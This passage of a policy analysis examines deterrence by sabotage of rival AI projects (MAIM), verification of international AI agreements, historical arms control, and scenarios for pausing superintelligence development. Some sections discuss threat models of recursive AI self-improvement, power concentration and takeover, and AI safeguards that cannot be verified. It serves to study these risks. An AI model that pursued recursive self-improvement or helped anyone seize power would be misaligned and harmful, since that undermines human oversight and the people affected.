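Weakness in one condition is hard to make up for elsewhere. Suppose that winning a race for dominance would be worth *V* more to a state than holding back, and that the state would lose *L* if sabotage ruined its attempt. If sabotage would succeed with probability *s*, the state does better by holding back when

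*s* × *L* > (1 − *s*) × *V*, or *s* > *V* / (*V* + *L*).

If *V* and *L* are equal, a 50 per cent chance of successful sabotage is enough. If dominance is worth ten times the possible loss, the chance must be 91 per cent. But sabotage succeeds only if the rival notices the project in time, decides to act and does enough damage. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, the combined chance is 51 per cent. To reach 91 per cent, each step would need a chance of about 97 per cent.

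*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a 2025 commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr for the research organisation RAND, argues that *L* may be very small, because a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it. A determined government may therefore have little to lose by continuing.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat should apply only to particularly dangerous methods of AI development. A state that gave up those methods could still build useful AI more slowly, so it would gain less by risking sabotage. A government that raced anyway would have to spend money protecting its project, which would leave less for research. This reply works as long as the slower route looks safe, but a government that suspects its rival of secretly taking the faster one will value getting there first much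 more.

### Drawing a red line

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", their term for recursive self-improvement by a large number of AI systems working together. In their example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

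The RAND critics see no obvious threshold for attacking a rival's AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but rivals still seem reluctant to risk such a response.

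However, developers hand over research to AI bit by bit, which is harder to notice than the failure of a national power grid. For example, METR found that AI help has nearly doubled the speed at which Anthropic's models improve. Officials in Beijing could see this as ordinary use of a good tool or as the early part of a recursion. Even Anthropic's staff might find it hard to say when the research had stopped needing people.

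David Abecassis of MIRI has objected that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections say a recursion would take months to years, and inspections would let states enforce earlier red lines if necessary. An earlier line leaves more time to respond but also covers more ordinary research, which would make attacks on harmless projects more likely.

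### Detecting a bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that neither the United States nor China could watch the other well enough for deterrence to work. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but they may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. The United States also has at least a dozen frontier developers, some with several sites, and foreign analysts might not understand a breakthrough at one of them in time.

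Agencies may miss a real bid for dominance or mistake a harmless project for one. In an example from AI Frontiers, American officials see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it is about to build superintelligence.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose an agency watches 20 projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. It has a 90 per cent chance of flagging that project and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. On average it raises 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two thirds of its alarms are false. Waiting for more evidence would reduce the errors but might leave too little time to act.

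Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce it. Governments would be frightened and poorly informed in any such race, but a standing policy of sabotage also gives them a reason to act on a weak alarm and gives their rivals a reason to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran responded to the 2025 strikes by shutting inspectors out of the most important sites, which suggests that sabotage could undermine the inspections MAIM relies on.

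Spying could also reduce concentration of power, because an agency that learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may learn how to copy its work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a state able to steal and use the leader's models can always catch up. Such theft would make a lasting monopoly less likely, but it would speed up the follower and give the leader another grievance.

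### Doing damage that lasts

Large data centres are hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues note that nobody can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles. They estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long as usual and could push the project's total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees would still be a danger. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years.

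But an attack on hardware doesn't stop other researchers from finding better methods. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that algorithms and chips will keep improving during a standoff until developers can surpass today's most advanced AI without huge data centres. They therefore expect MAIM to slow AI temporarily but not to halt it.

If an attack destroyed nine tenths of a project's chips and its owner could not replace any, better methods would make up for the loss within about two years, and perhaps in less than one, at the rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier. Interrupting a training run would delay the project much less, and copies of finished models could survive elsewhere.

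In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They differ partly because they are considering different goals. An attacker would need to hit only a few sites to interrupt the leading project, but far more to stop a large country from developing advanced AI at all.

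Cyberattacks may also become less effective. AI systems could find and repair weaknesses in a developer's software, and governments would probably guard important projects more closely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the standoff would become dangerously unstable if missiles were the only way left to stop a project. A mistaken belief about what was happening inside one data centre could then start a nuclear crisis.

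Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM would last only some years, and think that would give states enough time to set up a more stable system. This is a reasonable aim, but countries that have just attacked each other's data centres may find it harder to agree on one.

### Would a government carry out the threat?

Governments would most readily take the steps that do the least damage. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies spy on their rivals and prepare cyberattacks against them even when tensions are low. Such steps therefore require little political courage.

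Secret attacks, however, make poor warnings. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for sabotage. But a developer that blames its own equipment will not conclude that it has crossed a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the risk of sabotage can deter a state that can't identify its attacker, but the state must still know that somebody attacked it. They also want early attacks to send a message when other communication fails, so those attacks can't be disguised as accidents.

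A missile strike would leave no such doubt, but the threat of one is much less credible. Iran hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war, and neither country has nuclear weapons. If the United States or China struck the other, it would be attacking a nuclear power over an AI project that might turn out to be harmless. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change once officials understand the stakes, and argue that governments could treat a bid for superintelligence as an act of war.

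The RAND critics fear that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both sides study every sign of progress and often misread it. According to AI Frontiers, this could escalate because each side expects an attack if it seems close to superintelligence, so each is tempted to attack first.

That temptation is probably weaker than it would be with nuclear weapons. A nuclear first strike might destroy the missiles that the victim would otherwise fire back. Destroying a rival's AI data centres leaves its hackers and missiles intact, so the attacker's own data centres are no safer. The danger grows if the AI itself could protect against an attack. Mazarr points out that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the strike. The rival would therefore have to act before that point, without knowing when it would come.

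Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each superpower could retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain by attacking first, but MAIM depends on acting first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the two work differently but do not consider this a flaw, because MAIM is meant to stop a project before it becomes dangerous.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each disperse, conceal and defend its data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient instead of restricting its pace. But Hendrycks and colleagues fear that even rumours of fortified data centres would alarm a rival.

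These opposite recommendations come largely from different expectations about how fast AI will progress. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. In that case, no single moment would allow one country to impose its will, and well-protected data centres would reassure everyone. If progress came in one sudden jump, a rival would have good reason to worry about a data centre it could neither see nor reach. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could change how leaders think.

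### How likely is a preventive war over AI?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, develops a framework of the variables that push states towards preventive war and applies it to AGI. RAND's version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers three scenarios and finds that war is unlikely, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

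One possible explanation is that a state with AGI would know what it could do and might expect to win a war easily, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to risk war over something it had never seen. Similarly, in the earlier model of preventive war, a state almost sure to win would attack even if its rival was unlikely to rise. MAIM is meant for the opposite case, in which the weaker side threatens the leader.

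Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons both for and against thinking that the threat of sabotage would work. One reason for doubt is that leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Another is that an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme. China and the United States also both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless.

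However, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if they could see its AI rapidly improving itself. AI also makes military strength harder to judge, so both sides might expect to win. An AI race would raise the stakes of a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, infers from the RAND study that if leaders go to war only when they believe in powerful AI, explaining the technology to them could make war more likely, though keeping them ignorant would be dangerous too. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which regularly briefs governments on AI.

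MAIM would also fail if governments didn't already believe in it, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. A president who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy won't threaten a war to stop it or take such a threat seriously. MAIM therefore needs leaders who are worried enough to sabotage a project but calm enough not to escalate further.

That disbelief may be fading. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in October 2026 he created the Super Intelligence Force. Low estimates that assume leaders are sceptical could soon be out of date. The argument from nuclear retaliation should last longer, because it does not depend on what leaders think of AI.

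### Can the leader promise not to exploit its lead?

A state will hold back only if it expects to be safe afterwards, and its rival also worries about being safe from the state in the lead. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that no state could trust another with superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could earn some of that trust, and how it might credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made this easy. The aim is to protect the United States from a preventive attack.

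One way is a costly signal, an action whose expense makes a promise more believable. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds:

- **Tying hands:** the government makes a public promise and loses its reputation if it breaks it.
- **Sunk costs:** it pays something now, whatever it does later.
- **Instalment costs:** it commits itself to future payments, again whatever it does.
- **Reducible costs:** it pays now and recovers the money if it keeps its promise.

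Sunk costs and instalment costs are poor signals of peaceful intent here. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a peaceful government. An aggressive government gains the same 10 plus a chance of dominance worth another 50. It would give up as much as 60 to look peaceful, so a rival learns nothing about a government's intentions from seeing it give up 10.

Reducible costs are more promising because they give even an aggressive government a reason to keep its word. The United States could place a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But by then the United States might be strong enough to take them back.

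AI weakens all of these signals by changing how much power the leader has, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A deposit of $1 trillion is about 3 per cent of what the American economy produces in a year. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same deposit would be about 0.3 per cent, while the gains from breaking the promise might be far larger. A state that no longer needed allies or trading partners would also care less about its reputation.

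Leaders change too, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Suppose a rival is 90 per cent confident that each American president will keep the promise. Its confidence that five presidents in a row will keep it is then only 59 per cent. The same person may also behave differently after gaining overwhelming power, and the rival cannot tell how from that person's earlier conduct.

The second approach is a foreclosure guarantee, which would make an attack very difficult or impossible. The United States might build AI systems that could not design decisive weapons, or that would always refuse to. The guarantee would then hold no matter who was president. But developers don't know how to make a model refuse reliably, and a rival would have to verify that there were no secret models without the restriction. AI systems that did only peaceful research could still make discoveries with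 military uses, or help build successors that lacked the safeguards.

Patell and Guest concede that these measures would probably fail to reassure a rival that was certain the United States would win and be hostile. Real governments are less certain. Suppose China thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China's independence. The combined risk is 6 per cent. If American restraint halved the last figure, the combined risk would fall to 3 per cent, which might be enough for China to prefer waiting to war.

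MAIM and restraint would be hard to pursue together, because a government that prepares to sabotage its rival's data centres will struggle to persuade that rival of its peaceful intentions.

### Whom would MAIM leave unchecked?

If MAIM worked, it would preserve a balance between the states that could sabotage one another. Most countries could not credibly threaten American or Chinese data centres, so they would have little influence over its terms. Hendrycks and colleagues also want licences for high-end chips, and chips that disable themselves if they are taken across a border without authorisation. They want to keep these chips from terrorists and rogue states, but the governments that issued the licences would decide who counted as a terrorist or a rogue state.

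If one state learned to protect its own AI projects while it could still sabotage others, deterrence would no longer be mutual, and that state could use the threat of sabotage to hold everyone else back. It could describe each attack on a lagging rival as a safety measure. RAND found that states are more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly, which makes this a serious worry.

MAIM would have less effect on companies. No foreign government will threaten to sabotage a data centre because its owner overcharges customers. If the threat kept the leading developer from automating its research, competitors would have more time to catch up, but the leader could still use its existing models and customers to dominate its home market.

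MAIM would also give governments a reason to take more control of their AI companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private developer, as part of American state power. If China might attack the United States over a company's experiment, American officials would want to decide which experiments the company could run, and they might end up running the project themselves.

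The threat of sabotage would protect citizens least. A ruler can use ordinary AI models to watch opponents and replace disobedient officials without threatening another superpower, so foreign inspectors looking for superintelligence could classify this as acceptable use. The ruler could also cite the danger of foreign sabotage to justify secrecy and emergency powers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave it to future research whether MAIM would make it easier for a small group to take over.

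Some measures that Patell and Guest designed to reassure foreign governments could also help with this problem. They suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert operations, and ending the exemptions that let the Pentagon hide some weapons programmes from most members of Congress. Congress would then be more likely to notice if a president prepared to use the same weapons at home.

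## Can rivals agree to hold back, and how long would it last?

Two rivals that both fear losing a race could agree to stop it if each can detect cheating by the other in time to respond. Governments did this with battleships in 1922, in a treaty that lasted about fourteen years. They tried again with atomic energy in 1946 but never reached an agreement.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material, and would license and inspect everything else. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

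Much of the dispute was about the order of these steps. Under Baruch's plan, other countries would first let the authority survey their uranium and inspect their territory, and the United States would give up its knowledge and bombs in later stages. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. A treaty would ban atomic weapons, every country would destroy its stock within three months, and governments would work out the controls afterwards.

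Each order would have left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have given up its secrecy and its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any.

The two governments also disagreed about the veto. Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment of a country that broke the agreement. Soviet leaders saw that American allies had a majority in the UN and could vote to punish them. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the American report behind the plan, thought Baruch's demand was pointless because no vote could force a great power to accept punishment. His report relied instead on warning time, because a country that seized the authority's plants would still need a long time to build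 bombs, and the others could respond in that time.

On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The first Soviet reactor had started up five days earlier, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

Better terms might not have helped. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained the design of the American bomb. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. Still, the case suggests that agreement is difficult while one side has a monopoly, because the leader then has the most to give up and the follower has the most to gain from catching up.

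### The naval treaties, 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended a race to build battleships. It fixed the total tonnage that each of five countries could have.

| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

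The United States could have built more ships than anyone else, but Congress did not want to pay for them. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a smaller fleet because he thought Japan would lose an unlimited race. His government wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage. American codebreakers read the instructions that allowed his delegation to settle for 60 per cent, and American negotiators held out for that figure. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their islands in the western Pacific.

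The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them for battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that foreign naval officers could watch. But it limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns without limiting how many a country could build. The navies then competed by building cruisers of almost exactly that size, and some Japanese and Italian ships were heavier than the treaty allowed. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on cruiser totals, and Britain, the United States and Japan did not set any until 1930.

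That second treaty was deeply unpopular in the Japanese navy. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi a few months after his government signed it, and he died the following year. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. Once free of the limits, it secretly built the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, compared with the old limit of 35,000.

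The limits on battleships saved a great deal of money and lasted as long as Japan's government wanted them. Japan could legally leave the treaty, so it didn't need to cheat. The low ratio of Japanese to American battleships made the treaty attractive to the United States in 1922, but it also gave Japanese nationalists their best argument against it.

### Inspection can help an attacker

Most weapons are harder to count than battleships, so verifying limits on them requires closer inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states usually refuse it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but the same information may help an enemy attack that state. If no level of access is both revealing enough and safe enough, both states keep arming even though they would save money by stopping.

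Inspections that verify an arms limit can also reveal a country's weaknesses. In Iraq in the 1990s, an inspector who could search Saddam Hussein's palaces for weapons could also help his enemies find him. In 1999 American officials admitted that their spies had worked under cover on UN inspection teams. The Soviet Union also refused foreign inspectors for most of the Cold War. In the late 1950s, inspectors would have discovered how few long-range missiles it had. The first treaty limiting American and Soviet missiles came in 1972, when each country could count the other's launch silos by satellite without permission.

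Satellites alone would not be enough to verify an AI agreement, so inspectors would have to enter the data centres. MIRI's *Summary: Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements about AI Development* (2026) describes how inspectors could count chips, check them for tampering and install cameras, possibly under an arrangement like the START treaties on nuclear weapons. But they would also see where the power and cooling enter the building, which would help a saboteur, and they might learn how the developer trains its models.

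Better technology could reduce that risk. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, outlines ways to check compliance with AI agreements and finds some workable. One scheme combines simple monitoring devices in each data centre with a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that would analyse the evidence without revealing either side's secrets. The report suggests this scheme might be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort. It describes much poorer prospects for checking AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where political resistance would be severe. An agreement could therefore cover how a model is trained but leave its military use unchecked.

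### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a complete draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team wants a halt that could last for decades, mainly because they fear that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The draft sets different rules for different amounts of training compute.

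| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring; only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

These limits are strict. The ban starts at a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Anyone can download models that took more compute than the draft would allow for a new one. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about five times as much.

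Governments would have to find the AI chips that already exist, track new ones as they leave the factory, and put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at their full rated speed, they would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so breaking the main ban with an unmonitored cluster would be very slow. But they could pass 10²² operations in about a week, so the cluster limit does much less to enforce the lower threshold.

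The draft also restricts research into better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a 16-chip cluster would be as useful in two years as a 144-chip cluster is today. Scher and colleagues would rather limit research than have inspectors monitor home computers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. They would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

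A country that tried to build superintelligence would first face diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, the members could disrupt the project through what the draft calls Protective Actions. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so the members would not have to prove intent. This last resort resembles MAIM, but with the red lines written down in advance.

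The draft agreement also includes a veto. A council made up at first of the United States and China would govern it, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions, so neither could expect that body to act against the other. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting each country's right to gather its own intelligence. In practice, each country would have to respond to the other's cheating itself, much as Acheson expected in 1946.

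Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They suggest starting with measures that build confidence and make AI projects more transparent.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course but does not predict it. In the scenario, the two governments reach a deal in 2029, let AI improve under a shared limit, and pause its development in 2035, when it matches top human experts.

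*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a contributor's essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that China might agree because it also fears moving too fast and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie. Under the plan, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down existing ones through sales records and electricity use, and move them to licensed data centres that both could audit. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop.

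The plan expects 98.5 per cent of existing chips to be found. The rest could train a powerful model. By ChinaTalk's median estimates, Chinese companies had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents outside foreign data centres, and 1.5 per cent of that is 27,000. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips would take about ten weeks to perform as many operations as Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-5. But the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

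This is one reason Plan A is meant to last years rather than generations. Another is that treaties collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. A third is that better algorithms might eventually let anyone train a dangerous model on a small cluster.

Plan A is also meant to stop economic growth from upsetting the balance. If AI made the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. The two countries would therefore confine the fastest growth to special zones that both could monitor.

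In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman replies that monitoring can show that a state has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as its leaders and relative power change. Japan's withdrawal from the naval treaties supports him. He adds that each side would still have to trust the original chip declarations, the monitoring devices and the inspectors. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute but not how they would make decisions together. This omission is serious because somebody has to decide when to raise the shared limit. MIRI's draft does have a decision rule, but it requires both countries' consent for any change.

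### How compute growth shortens an agreement

The agreement may become harder to sustain even if both sides keep their promises. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends Gan's model of one frontier developer to cover a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower again needs about 12 months to catch up if the leader stops.

Catching up takes longer than six months because much of the follower's progress comes from the leader. In a simplified version of the model, the follower's own research moves it forward at speed *a*, and diffusion closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops, catching up takes

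ln(1 + *δG* / *a*) / *δ*

months. In the full scenario, diffusion accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first. As the gap closes, the follower has less to copy and must rely more on its own slower research.

Suppose both countries pause for 36 months. Their models stay as they are, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. A follower that started cheating later would have more chips for its secret research. If it started after two years, it would need only 5.74 months to catch up. The leader would have less than half as long to notice and respond as it would have had at the start of the pause, even though the visible gap had not changed.

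Inspection can deter this only if both countries are willing to pay for it. Gan gives each outcome a score. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, an open race is worth 1, and successful cheating is worth 3.2. A cheater that the other side catches in time ends up in an open race. If monitoring would uncover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the cheater needs *w* months to catch up, it escapes with probability e^(−*mw*). Cheating does not pay if

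3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5,

which requires *m* × *w* to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
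| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 at month 18.9, and after that at least one country would rather race than pay it. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would remain possible until month 31.8. Beyond that point the pause would end before a cheater could catch up, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never sign.

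These numbers follow from a scenario's assumptions and are not estimates of how long a real treaty would last. Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the values he assigns to national survival and control, which largely determine the scores. He also tests the much higher risks of catastrophe in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Under those risks, a renewed race would at first be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating, and the follower would know this. Cooperation would be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race less dangerous.

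The standard of deterrence is also low, since a cheater has a 68 per cent chance of success at the minimum level of monitoring. A government that would accept no more than a 10 per cent chance would need six times as much monitoring. That would cost each country about 5.2 at the start, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, not the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe. If a country lost as much in security by opening its data centres as it spent on monitoring, its total loss would double, and there would be no agreement in this example.

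The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates, because as long as compute grows during a pause, a country that breaks the agreement can move faster than it could have at the start. Gan's remedies are cheaper monitoring, a quicker response and shared safety research. Matching the follower's safety research to the leader's would keep cooperation possible until month 25.5. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, however, cooperation would end at month 10.9.

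An agreement is harder to reach when both sides have equal compute. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so at the original cost of monitoring, the agreement could never start. This gives the United States another reason to keep its export controls while it negotiates. But Japan's resentment of its 60 per cent ratio suggests that an agreement that depends on one side staying weaker may also give that side a reason to leave.

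Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, more than three times as long as cooperation survives in Gan's main example. One way to address this gap is to stop usable compute from growing. Plan A would let each side destroy the other's new chips if the deal broke down, perhaps through remote switches. If this worked, a cheater could not count on using the extra compute built up during the pause.

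### What the United States and China have agreed

No such agreement is under negotiation, as far as public accounts show. In late September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House said the talks would begin by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to the Greek technology publication InfoCom, the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what information the two sides would share.

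Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry called the talks an "important pathway" but wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the work had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release, but did not mention any limit on compute or capabilities.

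Even the warning channel would require both governments to first make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on when to tell each other, according to the consultant Paul Triolo in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. One likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved close to the most that relations currently allow. China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so it is reluctant to accept limits.

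Small steps can still lead to larger agreements. The American and Soviet governments set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed on their first limits on missiles nine years later. If China and the United States took about as long, their first limit on AI would come in 2035, six years later than Plan A requires. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to control the pace of AI research. Lifland and colleagues now think it may be better to start with American rules and extend them abroad, although Plan A puts the international deal first.

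### Two leaders and everyone else

An agreement between the United States and China would divide power between them more than it would spread power to other countries. MIRI's draft would deny countries that stayed out any AI chips that could be used to build superintelligence. Countries that joined would follow rules that, at first, only the US and Chinese governments could change. Plan A would make other countries something like non-voting observers and give them access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the new wealth. Its supporters consider even this a courtesy, because they think no other country could do much with AI on its own.

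That underrates the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which control steps in chipmaking that neither leader can yet replace. These three would be giving up their best bargaining position. MIRI's draft at least allows the council to admit other states with special influence over AI development.

Unequal treaties can last if the weaker members get enough in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons but promised the others access to peaceful nuclear technology, and 191 parties have joined since it took effect in 1970. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and built their own bombs, and North Korea withdrew.

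Two rivals of similar strength are safer than a single winner, but whether this balance lasts depends on what happens after a pause. In Gan's model, a two-year pause that both countries keep lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7 per cent, but only if the first country to finish developing its AI removes the danger posed by the other, for example by intervening against it. If the other country also finishes, the chance is 79 per cent. The 7 per cent figure therefore depends on one country eventually gaining the kind of power over its rival that early restraint is supposed to prevent.

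Companies would lose some independence, because they could train large models only at sites that both governments monitored. As with a domestic cap on capabilities, though, those behind could catch up with the leaders.

An agreement between rivals would not remove the danger of a takeover from inside a state. Plan A would pause AI development only when AI matches top human experts, and by then a ruler could use it to replace most officials. MIRI's draft would stop development much earlier but leave existing models available. Plan A would eventually let trustworthy AI systems block coups and control nuclear weapons, but not until about 2040.

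One part of Plan A could give smaller countries more influence. The United States might build some of its new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build some in Canada, so that either leader could have the other's chips destroyed without attacking its territory. The host governments would have physical control over data centres that both leaders needed.
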